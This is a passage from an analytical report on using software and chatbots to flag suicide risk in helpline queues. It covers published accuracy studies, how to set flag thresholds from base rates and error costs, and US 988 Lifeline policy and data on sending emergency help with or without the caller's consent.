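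Asking everyone about suicide in the automatic welcome message might help more, because the software could rank people by their answers instead of by predicted risk. A service should test this first, because some people might leave if a crisis line's first message was an automated question about suicide.

### What models have achieved on other helplines

Researchers on several other services have tested newer kinds of software, mostly on stored conversations.

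Two Hong Kong projects aim to detect suicide risk. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2021) built a model, described in *Detecting suicide risk using knowledge-aware natural language processing and counseling service data*, that found 87% of crisis cases and raised false alarms in about 6% of the other cases. When it flagged a crisis, it was right 65% of the time. These rates imply that about 11% of the cases were crises. If only 2% were, the same detection and false-alarm rates would make fewer than one in four flags right.

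Xu, Chan and colleagues, in *Network-based prediction of the disclosure of ideation about self-harm and suicide*, tried to predict when someone was about to mention suicide or self-harm. They used 49,770 sessions from Open Up, a 24-hour text counseling service. Their model measured how closely the words in one part of a conversation were related to the words in others. Given one passage from just before a disclosure and another from elsewhere, it would rank the pre-disclosure passage higher about 79% of the time. The model can't order a queue, but it might prompt a responder with two chats open to look at the one where a disclosure is more likely.

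At Sahar, the Israeli chat service, Levi-Belz and colleagues gave their model a harder task, which was to pick out imminent risk among chats with people who were all suicidal. It found 49% of the imminent-risk chats, and 47% of its flags were correct. They had designed it mainly to learn which kinds of language mattered, so it counted phrases from a prepared list, and a modern language model might do better. Still, the result illustrates how much easier it is to find suicidal people in a general queue than to decide which of them to answer first.

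*Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* reports the most encouraging recent result. Operators on Lebanon's national suicide-prevention line had filled in the Columbia scale during calls. The researchers defined high risk as suicidal thoughts with a method, some intent or a plan. They trained models on 237 calls and tested them on 60, of which 18 were high risk. The best model, a version of Meta's open language model Llama, used transcripts that other software had translated from Arabic into English. It correctly flagged 16 of the 18 high-risk calls (88.9%) and wrongly flagged six of the other 42.

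With only 18 high-risk calls, the best model's true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 97%. Its measured sensitivity is also probably a little too high. *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* compares five tuned language models in each of the two languages, and their sensitivity for high risk ranged from 28% to 89%. Choosing the best model by its score on the test calls favors one that did well on those calls partly by chance.

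The study also gives a real example of the accuracy problem. Without extra training, an Arabic-centered model answered "no" for all 60 calls. It was 70% accurate but missed all 18 people at high risk.

The models analysed whole transcripts of calls lasting five to ten minutes, by which time the operator had usually asked about suicide. The researchers therefore suggest using the software to send calls to a supervisor for review, set priorities for follow-up, or remind an operator to complete the assessment. They don't propose using it to decide whose call to answer.

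| Service | Text the model read | What it looked for | Share found | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis Text Line | Opening messages | Severe imminent risk | 86% | Not given |
| Hong Kong, 2021 study | Counseling sessions | Crisis | 87% | 65% |
| Lebanon's helpline | Whole calls, translated | Suicidal thoughts with a method, intent or plan | 89% | 73% |
| Sahar | Whole chats | Imminent risk among suicidal users | 49% | 47% |

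These systems shouldn't be ranked by their percentages, because their targets and base rates differ so much. SafeUT's model, which Broadbent and colleagues tested on whole encounters, found 62% of its target cases, but it isn't necessarily worse than the Lebanese model. The column showing what each model read matters most for ordering a queue. Only Crisis Text Line's figure comes from opening messages, and it also has the least published detail.

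A newer study does use Crisis Text Line's conversations. In *Text Psychometrics*, Low, Mair and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which conversations would end with a call to the emergency services. They compared 206 that did with 2,152 in which the texter had suicidal thoughts but no plan, means or time frame. They left out everyone in between, so the task was easier than the one a responder faces.

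The model's precision, averaged over the possible thresholds, rose from about 0.52 after the first 28 messages to 0.62 with the whole conversation. Guessing would score the same as the base rate, but the article gives that as 9% in its text and 22% in a chart caption, so it isn't clear how much better than guessing the model was. People leave the queue well before the 28th message, but Low and colleagues suggest that such a model might alert a supervisor sooner.

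The more relevant result for emotion flags is that mentions of lethal means contributed about eight times as much to the model's predictions as depressed mood did, about 20 times as much as agitation and 28 times as much as hopelessness. Mentions of the police also ranked high, but that may be partly circular, since people are more likely to discuss the police when a responder is thinking of sending them.

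### Fifteen chatbots and 50 clinicians

General-purpose chatbots need no training on helpline data, so a small service could try one far more easily than it could build its own model. Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026), in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, tested how well they judge urgency. The team used GPT-5.4 to write 112 short psychiatric cases, a psychiatrist checked them all, and another model turned each into a message from the person or a relative. The chatbot had to choose one of four levels:

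- routine care
- an assessment within a week
- an assessment within 24 to 48 hours
- emergency help now

The chatbots rated the urgency too low in 23 of 415 emergency trials, or 5.5%, with a plausible range from 1.8% to 15.9%. In all 23, they recommended an assessment within 24 to 48 hours. Their explanations often described the person as getting much worse, but cited the absence of suicidal intent or some other standard sign of an emergency.

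Of the chatbots' 786 wrong answers, 763 (97.1%) rated the case as too urgent. Overall accuracy ranged from 42% to 72% across the chatbots. They did worst on cases that needed an assessment within a week, getting 19.6% right, compared with the 25% expected from picking a level at random.

A queue can work even when the labels are wrong, as long as people are in roughly the right order. Weilnhammer and colleagues found that the chatbots ranked the cases similarly and differed mainly in their cutoffs between urgency levels. When the team adjusted each chatbot's cutoffs to correct for its bias, accuracy improved and the chatbots caught just as many emergencies. The adjustment also worked on newly worded messages, although these described the same 112 cases.

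Overstating urgency still makes automated ranking less useful, because everyone given the top label must then be ordered some other way, presumably by arrival. The published error rates imply that the chatbots called roughly 37% of cases emergencies when 25% were. The chatbots' confidence ratings wouldn't help to order these cases, because they were high in 95.6% of answers, including all 23 missed emergencies.

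Clinicians didn't agree closely either. Fifty of them rated the same cases, and each case received five to eight ratings. Two clinicians chose the same level 63.1% of the time, and a clinician and a chatbot did so 58.2% of the time. These figures are weak evidence of how chatbots compare with psychiatrists, because the study's records list only one of the 50 clinicians as a psychiatrist and give no specific specialty for 38. The clinicians also spent less than two minutes on each case. Two of the researchers work for Microsoft, which sells a chatbot and paid for the ratings.

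The messages were also very different from those sent to a crisis line. A typical one had 564 words and contained every fact needed to choose a level, while three opening texts of 160 characters hold fewer than 100 words. The chatbots never had to notice missing information or ask for it. They also only had to assign a label, which is easier than getting someone to help, a step at which chatbots often fail.

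The team ran the tests mainly in March 2026, and companies have since released stronger models. These may do better, but newer versions weren't consistently more accurate within the four model families the study compared. Gemini Pro improved by 25 percentage points, while Claude Sonnet and GPT-5 got slightly worse. A service would have to repeat the test on its own messages each time it changed models.

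### Whether ranking improves what happens to people

The evidence on automated ranking covers only how quickly helplines respond. There seems to be no published trial in which a helpline ranked some people's messages by software, answered others in order of arrival, and compared how the two groups fared.

ReachOut, an Australian youth mental health service, installed software on its peer-support forum that sorts new messages into four levels, from "green" for those the community can handle to "crisis". Moderators see a list of the urgent messages that nobody has answered. *Improving Moderator Responsiveness in Online Peer Support Through Automated Triage* studies the system in live use and evaluates how the moderators responded, but it doesn't establish whether the young people were any safer.

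*Deep Learning and Large Language Models for Audio and Text Analysis* (2024), a Chinese hotline study, compares staff scores and a language model's scores with callers' later suicidal acts. In one example, staff and the model both gave a 13-year-old girl 6 out of 16, a low-to-moderate risk, partly because she expressed helplessness and confusion but no clear plan. Follow-up recorded a suicidal act. In another, staff gave a 32-year-old man 8 and the model gave him 9, a high risk, and follow-up recorded no suicidal act. Averaging the two scores wouldn't have changed either rating. Two examples can't show how often both scores fail to match the outcome, but a second opinion is of limited use when it relies on the same signs as the first. The girl's case also gives some support for paying attention to emotion when a caller expresses no clear plan.

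Answering people in danger sooner probably does some good, because some will have begun a suicide attempt and others will leave if nobody replies. But the size of the benefit is unknown, and so is the harm to people whom the software misses and moves further back in the queue. That harm isn't measured by the average waiting time for flagged texters, which excludes them.

A helpline that hesitates to switch off its ranking for half of its texters could instead compare those who score just above the flag's threshold with those who score just below it. The two groups are almost equally at risk, but the first goes to the front of the queue while the second waits. The comparison would show how an earlier answer affected the number who left before anyone replied, the number who needed an emergency call, and how suicidal texters felt by the end. A service that has kept its scores, waiting times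 and conversation records could do this without changing anyone's place in the queue.

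## Setting the threshold and counting false alarms

The right threshold for a flag depends on how bad a miss and a false alarm would be, and on how rare real crises are. *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention*, by Akshay Swaminathan and colleagues (2023), describes in unusual detail how Cerebral, an American online mental health clinic, chose its threshold. Several of the researchers worked for Cerebral.

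### Cerebral's crisis detector

Cerebral's patients write to their care team about everything from rescheduling an appointment to wanting to die. The detector looks for messages that a crisis specialist should see, including those about possible thoughts of suicide or of killing someone else, domestic violence, and self-injury without intent to die. Ambiguous messages such as "I need help" and "I'm so depressed" also count, so the detector covers much more than imminent risk.

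A message goes through up to four steps:

1. A filter searches it for 275 words and phrases, including "hopelessness", "feel terrible" and "negative thoughts". A message with none of them goes no further.
2. A logistic regression model, which adds up weights for words and short phrases, estimates the probability that the message is a crisis.
3. If the probability is above the threshold, the software posts the message to the crisis team's channel on Slack, a workplace chat program.
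4. A specialist reads the message and clicks a button to record whether the flag was right.

In October 2022 patients sent 102,471 messages, of which about 0.55% were crises. The filter passed 9,795 messages to the model. The published rates imply that the model flagged about 785, 516 correctly and about 270 wrongly, for a precision of 66%. That is roughly 25 alerts a day, nine of them false. Precision varied from 48% on the worst day to 85% on the best.

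Only 5.4% of the messages that passed the filter were crises, so if specialists had been alerted on distress words alone, almost 95% of the alerts would have been false alarms.

Specialists assessed flagged messages a median of 8 to 13 minutes after the patient sent them, depending on the day. Before the detector, the average response time was more than nine hours. The comparison somewhat overstates the improvement, because a few messages left overnight can raise an average a lot but barely affect a median. The new figure also excludes crises the software missed, and it measures the time until a specialist clicked a button, not until the patient got a reply. But these problems are unlikely to explain a drop from hours to minutes. Specialists usually dealt with an alert within a minute of seeing it, and most of the remaining delay came from the software, which checked for new messages only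 every ten minutes.

### How far to trust the error rates

The article reports a specificity of 97%, but this covers only messages that passed the filter. The filter had already set aside more than 92,000 messages, nearly all of them harmless. Across all the month's messages, the system wrongly flagged about 270 of 101,900 non-crisis messages, a specificity of about 99.7%.

Sensitivity, on the other hand, is probably lower than the reported 97.5%, which also leaves out the crises that the filter dropped. The article's text describes four of these, with phrases such as "tired of being alive" and "not exist" that weren't on the filter's list, but a table lists 28. The model missed another 13. The whole system therefore found 516 of 533 crises (97%) if the filter dropped four, or 516 of 557 (about 93%) if it dropped 28.

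Even the 93% depends on staff having noticed the misses. Staff who found a crisis in an unflagged message during their normal work were supposed to pass it to the specialists, who logged it as a miss. The team assumed that every other unflagged message was harmless. If one in 1,000 of them was a crisis that nobody reported, there would be about 100 more misses, and sensitivity would fall to 78%. Checking a random sample of unflagged messages would have shown whether many crises had gone unreported.

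The detector had done far worse in an earlier test on 481 stored messages, about a third of them crises. It found 99% of the crises, but its specificity was only 12%, so it flagged around 440 of the messages. Of those flags, 35% were right, which is barely better than flagging every message.

The most likely reason is that many of the non-crisis messages in that test came from patients who reported a crisis within the next seven days. One of these patients wrote, "I want nothing. I used to want things, now I don't want anything". That message is much harder to distinguish from a crisis message than "Thanks for helping me meet with someone", a kind of message common in ordinary traffic.

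The team's statistical check of this explanation is less convincing. In October the model ranked a random crisis message above a random non-crisis message about 98% of the time, compared with 82% in the earlier test. When the team randomly discarded non-crisis messages from October until crises were as common as in the earlier test, the figure fell to 82%. But this should leave the measure about the same on average, so something else probably changed in the analysis.

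The 12% matters for helplines because people waiting for a crisis line probably write more like the patients in the earlier test. A developer can't assume that a specificity measured on appointment requests will hold in a queue where nearly everyone is distressed.

### From a cost ratio to a threshold

To choose a threshold, the team asked six clinicians, business leaders and data scientists how many false alarms they would be willing to read to avoid missing one crisis. After discussing the answers, they settled on 20.

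A ratio like this leads directly to a threshold. Let *p* be the probability that a message is a crisis, and count a false alarm as costing 1 and a miss as costing 20. Flagging the message is a mistake only if it isn't a crisis, so the expected cost is 1 − *p*. Leaving it unflagged is a mistake only if it is one, so the expected cost is 20*p*. Flagging is better when:

20*p* > 1 − *p*, or *p* > 1 ÷ (1 + 20) ≈ 0.048

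Staff should therefore see any message with more than about a 4.8% chance of being a crisis. The threshold would be 9.1% with a ratio of 10 and 2% with a ratio of 50.

The 4.8% is the lowest probability of a crisis at which a message is worth flagging. A service should expect higher precision overall, because many flagged messages will score much higher than that. Cerebral's staff were willing to read 20 false alarms to avoid one miss, but they got about one false alarm for every two crises found.

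The same ratio can be used to compare whole policies. This table uses the 557 crises in the article's table, 28 of which the filter dropped:

| Policy for October's messages | Misses | False alarms | Cost (20 × misses + false alarms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing | 557 | 0 | 11,140 |
| Flag every message | 0 | 101,914 | 101,914 |
| Flag everything that passes the filter | 28 | 9,266 | 9,826 |
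| Cerebral's detector | 41 | about 270 | about 1,090 |

By this measure, the detector is about ten times better than having no flag. Flagging every message that contained a listed term would have been only slightly better than doing nothing.

The ratio of 20 comes from six people, none of whom took part as a patient. They were also asked about reading messages, which takes a specialist about a minute. They would presumably have named a smaller number if every false alarm had meant phoning a patient at midnight.

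Comparing how bad a miss is with how bad a false alarm is can also help in choosing between models. The neural network that Broadbent and colleagues tested on SafeUT's conversations produces about 33 fewer misses per 1,000 encounters than their simpler word-counting model, but about 42 more false alarms. At those thresholds, the neural network is the better choice if a miss is at least 1.3 times as bad as a false alarm. Few services would dispute that a miss is that much worse if a flag only prompts a supervisor to look at the conversation.

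### Why the published cutoff was 0.01

Cerebral's results table gives a threshold of 0.01, not 0.048. Taken literally, 0.01 means one miss is as bad as 99 false alarms. The team may have found it by trying different cutoffs and keeping the one with the lowest weighted total of misses and false alarms. That method gives the same answer as the formula only if the model is well calibrated, so that, for example, about 5% of the messages it scores at 0.05 are crises.

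Cerebral's model was not well calibrated for live use. The team trained it on messages of which 32% were crises, so that it had enough examples of crises to learn from, but only 5.4% of the messages it scored in October were crises. A model trained this way tends to overestimate risk. If the crisis rate were the only difference between the two sets of messages, a message with a true 4.8% chance of being a crisis would score about 0.29. Consistent with this, the team found that scores between 0.1 and 0.5 were too high.

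The bigger problem is that the 0.01 cutoff doesn't fit the other published figures. The median score of October's non-crisis messages was 0.019, so a cutoff of 0.01 would have flagged more than half of the non-crisis messages that the model scored, but the reported specificity implies that it flagged 3%. A cutoff of 0.048 doesn't fit either, because a quarter of the non-crisis messages scored above 0.069. At least one of these figures must be wrong or refer to a different version of the model. I would trust the 66% precision more than the cutoff, since specialists marked real alerts one by one, and I would not copy the 0.01 into another system.

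Training on extra crisis examples is common and often sensible. Low and colleagues trained their Crisis Text Line model on equal numbers of emergency cases and conversations with suicidal thoughts but no plan, although emergency services become involved in fewer than 1% of the helpline's conversations. A service that trains a model this way has to adjust the model's scores using a sample of ordinary messages before applying the formula.

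### The same flag in four places

Suppose a flag has 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity wherever it runs. The ratio of correct flags to false alarms is then:

(people at risk ÷ people not at risk) × (sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity))

The second part is 0.95 ÷ 0.05, or 19. Everything else depends on the base rate:

| What the flag looks for | Base rate | Correct flags per 10,000 | False alarms per 10,000 | Precision |
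|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-risk encounters on SafeUT | 14.7% | 1,394 | 427 | 77% |
| Emergency referrals on SafeUT | 1.95% | 185 | 490 | 27% |
| Crisis messages at Cerebral | 0.54% | 51 | 497 | 9% |
| ChatGPT users with signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week | 0.15% | 14 | 499 | 3% |

The number of false alarms barely changes between the rows, while the number of correct flags falls by 99%. The share of Cerebral's flags that were right was much higher than the 9% in the table because its detector's specificity across all messages was 99.7%, not 95%. At ChatGPT's base rate, a flag with 95% sensitivity would need a specificity of almost 99.9% for half of its flags to be right.

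The 0.15% comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), and the company doesn't appear to have published a newer figure. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* later reported more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users. If the share is unchanged, about 1.35 million people a week show these signs. The flag in the table would find nearly 1.3 million of them and wrongly flag about 45 million other users.

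The 0.15% is uncertain for the same reason. OpenAI warns that small differences in how it measures such rare conversations can change the result a lot. If the true share were 0.10% and its method wrongly counted one in 2,000 of the other users, OpenAI would report 0.15%.

Newer models can do much better than 95%. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026) describes a test of a classifier built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 for Sona, a mental health chatbot. On conversations labeled by four clinical experts, the classifier flagged all 58 with ongoing active suicidal thoughts and only two of the 309 others. But 16% of those conversations were positive. At a base rate of 0.15%, the same error rates would mean about 19% of flags were correct, and the margin of error on the specificity alone puts that figure anywhere from 6% to 43%.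 The comparison group also left out conversations with weaker warning signs, which are the most likely to cause false alarms.

The false alarm rate also depends on whether a service counts messages, conversations or people. If a flag has a specificity of 99.7% per message and its errors are independent, someone who sends 50 harmless messages in a week has about a 14% chance of at least one false alarm. A flag that is rarely wrong about a single message can therefore raise false alarms for a large share of a service's most frequent users.

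### A place in the queue, a staff review or a police visit

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the flag triggers. If the response is mild, the threshold can be very low. *From Needs Assessment to Pre-Trial Specification* describes a chatbot for people with depression in Hong Kong that pauses its normal replies and shows hotline numbers when it detects terms such as "death" or "giving up". Someone who writes about giving up smoking might also see the numbers, but this would be little more than a nuisance.

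As noted earlier, high-risk people gain places in the queue when the flag's sensitivity exceeds the share of the queue it flags. Adding one more person to the priority group raises the sensitivity by more than the share flagged only if that person's risk is above the queue's average. The best threshold for a simple two-group queue is therefore the base rate, which would be 10% in the earlier example, where six of 60 people were at high risk, and about 2% for imminent risk on a crisis line. A lower threshold would put so many people in the priority group that each of them would move up fewer places.

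For other responses, a service has to choose a cost ratio. In this table, only Cerebral's ratio comes from a real service:

| What the flag triggers | False alarms as bad as one miss | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| A helpline number on the screen | 200 | 0.5% |
| A specialist reads the message | 20 (Cerebral) | 4.8% |
| A specialist phones the person | 5 | 17% |
| Police visit the person | 1 | 50% |

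The threshold in the last row should not be close to zero, even though a death is far worse than an unwanted police visit, because the harm of a miss is only the harm that the visit would have prevented. Some people would have survived without it, and others would die despite it. An unwanted visit can also be dangerous or put someone off asking for help again. A service might reasonably choose a ratio of 3 instead of 1, but the threshold would still be 25%, about five times the one for reading a message.

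Staff time also limits where a service can set its threshold. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, a trained person reviews every alert before it goes to a user's chosen contact, and the company aims to do this within an hour. This is a sensible check, but if one reviewer could check 500 flags a week, covering all of ChatGPT's users would take about 92,000 reviewers with the flag that has 95% sensitivity and specificity, and 2,700 even with a perfect flag. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with the messages it has to review. A correct flag helps little if nobody reads it in time, so a service may have to raise its threshold or hire more reviewers.

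Services that set the threshold too high may not find out for a long time, because misses often go unnoticed. In Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no parent received an alert. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputes the findings. Two alerts across all 450 prompts isn't a miss rate, since not every prompt necessarily called for an alert. A fault in linking the accounts could also look the same as a high threshold.

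Serious responses are easier to justify after a second check. At Cerebral's base rate, a flag with 95% sensitivity and specificity is right 9% of the time. With a second, independent check that has the same error rates, about 66% of the people flagged by both are in crisis, but the two checks together find only 90% of crises. The second check also has to use new information, which a reviewer can get by contacting the person and asking about a plan.

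Sona's results illustrate how much such questions can change the picture. In the second phase of the study, which enrolled 650 people with at least mild symptoms of depression or anxiety, the system raised 284 alerts. Of these, 234 came from a questionnaire and 50 from conversations with the chatbot. Clinicians completed 71 assessments with people they managed to reach:

- 30 found neither recent suicidal thoughts nor a past attempt.
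- 40 found one or the other, but no current thoughts of suicide.
- One found current thoughts of suicide.

So 58% of the assessed alerts were right if the aim was to find anyone with recent suicidal thoughts or a past attempt, but only 1.4% were right if the aim was to find someone thinking about suicide at that moment. The people clinicians couldn't reach may have been at higher or lower risk than those they assessed. If Sona had sent police for every alert, nearly all the visits to the people assessed would have been to someone with no current suicidal thoughts. Instead, one alert led to a police visit, after the person texted a clinician about current suicidal thoughts and a concrete plan. When the police arrived, the person denied any intent to die, and nobody took them to hospital.

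## Escalating to emergency help: helpline rules and practice

American crisis lines, like Sona's clinicians, are supposed to talk with the person before involving the police, and the national network has a written policy for this. The first version was approved in 2008 and became binding on the network's centers in January 2012. The current version is 988 Lifeline's *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2024). It was due for review in May 2026, but 988 Lifeline's *Research and Evaluation* page still lists the 2024 text.

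### The Lifeline's policy, step by step

The policy takes effect when a responder believes that someone is at imminent risk, or discovers that an attempt is already under way. 988 Lifeline allows a responder to conclude that risk is imminent if the person wants to die, intends to, and is able to carry it out. The danger must lie in "the very near future", but the policy sets no number of hours. From there the steps are:

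1. Seek the person's cooperation in keeping themselves safe.
2. Use the least invasive measure that will work. This might be a safety plan, a friend who stays with them, a lift to hospital, or a mobile crisis team, which brings mental health care to wherever the person is.
3. Consult a supervisor, who must be reachable at all hours. A colleague of the same rank doesn't count.
4. Send emergency services without consent only as a last resort, if the person still can't or won't act to stay safe, or if an attempt is under way.
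5. Confirm that the emergency services reached the person, and follow a set plan if they didn't.
6. Review the decision with a supervisor afterwards, ideally within 72 hours, even if the person agreed to the help.

At the fourth step, once the other options have failed, the responder must request help "with or without" the person's consent. The first step can still apply when an attempt is under way. If someone has taken some action but could still stop, the responder must try to make them safer before calling anyone.

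The policy describes supervisor approval before a dispatch as the ideal, but leaves each center to decide when a responder must ask for advice. Mental Health Minnesota, one of the network's centers, has its counselors judge imminent risk in consultation with a supervisor "if available".

Reviewers use the review form to check whether the responder built rapport, completed a thorough assessment, tried to include the person's wishes and ran out of other options. They also check whether the written record matches the conversation, which it did not in the Veterans Crisis Line case.

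### Thirty-three attempts in progress

The network wrote the policy because of what researchers had heard on its phone lines. In the silent monitoring study by Mishara and colleagues, which also counted the unasked questions about suicide, listeners identified 33 calls in which an attempt was clearly under way. National Suicide Prevention Lifeline (2010) gives the fullest account of them:

| What the listeners observed | Calls |
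|---|---|
| Emergency services sent | 6 |
| Caller changed their mind | 8 |
| Caller refused help, and the responder accepted this | 9 |
| Responder made no attempt to send help or stop the attempt | 10 |

Nineteen calls ended with no observed reduction in risk. The listeners didn't know whether any of these callers died, and a center may have sent help after the call ended. But the handling of some calls is hard to excuse. One caller grew increasingly incoherent over an hour and then stopped responding, and the responder told them to call back and hung up. After two calls in which someone might have died without any help, the researchers asked their ethics committee for permission to break confidentiality and alert the emergency services themselves.

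The listeners first counted more than 180 attempts, then cut the number to 33 by keeping only those that left no reasonable doubt. Although they were trained and had heard every word of the calls, they could be sure about fewer than one in five, though the rest weren't necessarily false alarms.

The centers believed they were already doing this properly. When the Lifeline spoke to the directors of all 130 centers in late 2007 and early 2008, 99% said they sent help for callers at imminent risk who refused it, but only 54% checked whether emergency services had reached the person. A developer who asks a service how it handles emergencies, without reviewing any actual cases, may get an equally reassuring answer.

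Dispatch rates also varied widely between centers. In 2007, four centers supplied data on 42,242 calls, and the share that led to an emergency dispatch ranged from 0.5% at one center to 8.5% at another. This 17-fold gap seems too large to be explained by differences between their callers alone.

### What responders did under the new policy

The best evidence on practice under the policy comes from *Helping Callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline* (Gould, Lake and colleagues, 2016). From February 2012, just after the policy became binding, responders at eight centers filled in a form after every call in which they judged the caller to be at imminent risk at any point. Of the 491 forms, 99 were for calls with an attempt in progress.

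| | All 491 calls | 99 calls with an attempt in progress |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency services sent with the caller's agreement | 19.1% | 30.3% |
| Emergency services sent without it | 24.6% | 47.5% |
| Emergency services sent at all | 43.4% | 76.8% |
| Risk fell enough that no rescue was needed | 39.1% | 10.1% |

Callers cooperated with at least one measure in 76.4% of calls, most often by taking a step of their own, such as working on a safety plan. The categories overlap, since a caller might agree to a follow-up call and still get an ambulance they didn't want. In another 86 calls, the responder didn't record that the risk had fallen far enough but still avoided using emergency services, usually because the caller accepted a milder measure.

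The 76.8% for attempts in progress is about twice the rate before the policy. In the 2007 follow-up of suicidal callers, responders sent help in about 38% of cases in which the caller had just taken some action to kill themselves. Both figures come from responders' own reports, so this comparison is fairer than the one with the six calls out of 33. The policy may well explain the rise, but four of the eight centers in the later study were chosen because they took part in a program to follow up suicidal callers, and those centers may have been better than average.

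A bigger limitation is that the responders decided which calls to report and described their own handling of them. Callers whose danger nobody recognized are not among the 491. The researchers also couldn't check whether a caller had been at imminent risk or whether the risk had fallen. Gould and colleagues acknowledge these limits and point out that they had no ethical way to ask people in that state for consent to a follow-up.

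Volunteers also intervened without the caller's agreement more often than paid staff did, in 42.7% of their imminent-risk calls compared with 23.7%. Both groups' callers fell into much the same risk groups, so the difference probably has something to do with the responders. Volunteers answered calls for fewer than seven hours a week on average, and paid staff for more than 28. The researchers suspect that practice gives people more ways to calm a dangerous situation, but they add that experienced staff might sometimes be too slow to send help.

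The caller's engagement with the responder mattered even more. Responders intervened without the caller's agreement in 18% of calls with engaged callers and 54% of calls with unengaged callers. Some of this difference is circular, because a caller who refuses everything will be rated as less engaged. Still, responders knew least about the callers who engaged least. In one group of 53 calls, nearly all the callers had said they intended to die, but the responder usually couldn't say whether they felt hopeless, alone or trapped. Responders intervened without consent in more than a third of those calls.

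Emotion was often hard to judge even from the caller's voice. On more than 30% of all the calls, the responder couldn't tell whether the caller was unusually agitated, and agitation is perhaps the feeling that best signals immediate danger.

### How often 988 sends emergency services now

The newest national figures come from *What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal?* (Drapeau, 2024), a white paper from Vibrant Emotional Health, the nonprofit that runs 988. Between late 2019 and 2023, centers that reported these data sent emergency services for 38,759 of about 1.97 million calls, or 2.0%. The national backup centers, which take calls that local ones can't answer, did so for 1.7% of calls.

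About 0.8% of calls at the first group of centers led to a dispatch without consent. In a further 0.3%, emergency services couldn't find the person and nobody recorded whether they had consented, so the true share is between 0.8% and 1.1%.

These percentages are small, but they apply to millions of calls. *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026), from the health policy research organization KFF, reports 15.8 million calls to 988 between its launch in July 2022 and March 2026. If the older rates still hold, those calls led to roughly 300,000 dispatches, 130,000 to 180,000 of them without consent.

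There are several reasons not to lean too hard on the 2%:

- It covers calls only. There seems to be no national figure for texts and chats, which matter most for a flag that reads messages.
- The number of local centers reporting fell from 92 to 20 over the period, and those that kept reporting may not be typical.
- Mobile crisis teams don't count as emergency services. NRI (2025) gives data from one state in which 21% of people who contacted the crisis center needed such a team, so a visit from somebody may be much more common than the 2% suggests.

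The figures also don't show how often police responded. CBS News' *Will 988 call the police?* reports that the data don't separate police from paramedics.

Emergency help doesn't always reach the person it is sent to. 988's counselors can't see a caller's exact location, though in rare cases they can ask a 911 dispatcher to trace it. In Drapeau's figures for the local centers, responders failed to find the person in about one dispatch in seven. At a New York center whose data informed the original policy, nearly a third of callers for whom the center requested a rescue were neither seen nor transported. A service that counts every dispatch as a person helped will overstate how many people it helped, whether a human or a flag prompted the dispatch.

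### When somebody else raises the alarm

Some people contact a helpline because they are worried about a friend or relative. These contacts are the closest thing in helpline practice to an automated flag, since the person said to be in danger hasn't asked for help and may not know that anyone is discussing them.

Under the Lifeline's policy, a responder to such a call must try to reach the person at risk directly, for example through a three-way call, and should find out who the caller is and how they know the person. The responder can also ask the caller to stay with the person or take them to a hospital. Responders should support a caller's wish to remain anonymous only in limited circumstances, such as when being named would put the caller in danger.

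When a third party calls about someone at imminent risk, helplines often send emergency help, usually without that person's consent. Between April and September 2021, 163 centers reported 4,649 such calls. They sent help without consent in 28% of them and with consent in 16%. When people at risk called for themselves, the two shares were almost equal, at about 26% each.

Drapeau also summarizes a 2022 study of 172 third-party calls, in which somebody contacted the emergency services in 58% of cases. They were more likely to do so when an attempt was in progress or planned within hours, but also when nobody could tell whether one was. Calling for help when in doubt may be right when a mother can't reach her son, but it would be dangerous in a system that raises hundreds of uncertain flags a day, because the people it had the least information about would be the most likely to have police sent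 to their door.

### The dispute over help without consent

By contrast, some grassroots hotlines outside the 988 network don't send help without the caller's consent, according to *The Problem With 988* (Leigh, Latty and colleagues, 2024).

The 33 monitored calls give some idea of how much the two rules differ. In nine of them, the caller refused help and the responder didn't press further. Those calls are failures under the Lifeline's policy, but a consent-only helpline would have to accept the refusal if it couldn't change the caller's mind. The ten calls in which the responder did nothing are failures under either rule, since respecting a caller's choice doesn't excuse a responder from offering help. More than half of the calls that alarmed the researchers therefore have little to do with the dispute over consent.

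The fullest case against rescue without consent comes from Leigh and colleagues, whose report Trans Lifeline, a peer-support phone line run by and for transgender people, helped to fund. They collected 210 survey responses and carried out 26 interviews with people who had been through mental health crises. Their objections are that:

- Police visits and forced hospital stays can injure or traumatize people and so deepen the crisis, with Black, LGBTQ+, disabled and poor people at the greatest risk.
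- A visit that starts with the person's agreement can turn into one they can't refuse.
- The decision rests on a responder's subjective impression and on the helpline's fear of legal liability.
- 988 advertises itself as confidential without telling people that it may send police, and people who learn this may stop asking for help.

They want helplines to end both these interventions and suicide risk assessment. Interviews and surveys of this kind can show what a forced intervention is like for the person, but not how often one goes wrong or what would have happened without it.

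*911 Fails People in Mental Health Crises* (Herman and Gorenstein, 2026) reports that, of all 911 calls, those about mental health are the most likely to involve police force. Dispatches that a crisis line requests may go better, because the line's responder can explain the situation, or worse, because the person didn't want anyone to come.

In a 2023 poll of 5,052 American adults that Drapeau cites, 41% worried that using 988 would bring the police and 40% that they would be forced to go to a hospital. CBS News, describing what seems to be the same poll, gives a figure of around one in five. The poll doesn't show how many people in a crisis decided against calling because of these worries. But if even a few percent did, they could easily outnumber the 1% or so of callers who get help without consent, and helpline records wouldn't include them.

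Leigh and colleagues also accuse 988 of secrecy, after their public-records requests to the federal agency that oversees it and data requests to several hotlines had little success. A few months earlier, Vibrant's white paper had partly addressed this by separating dispatches with consent from those without, but it gives no total for the whole network and doesn't report what happened to the people concerned.

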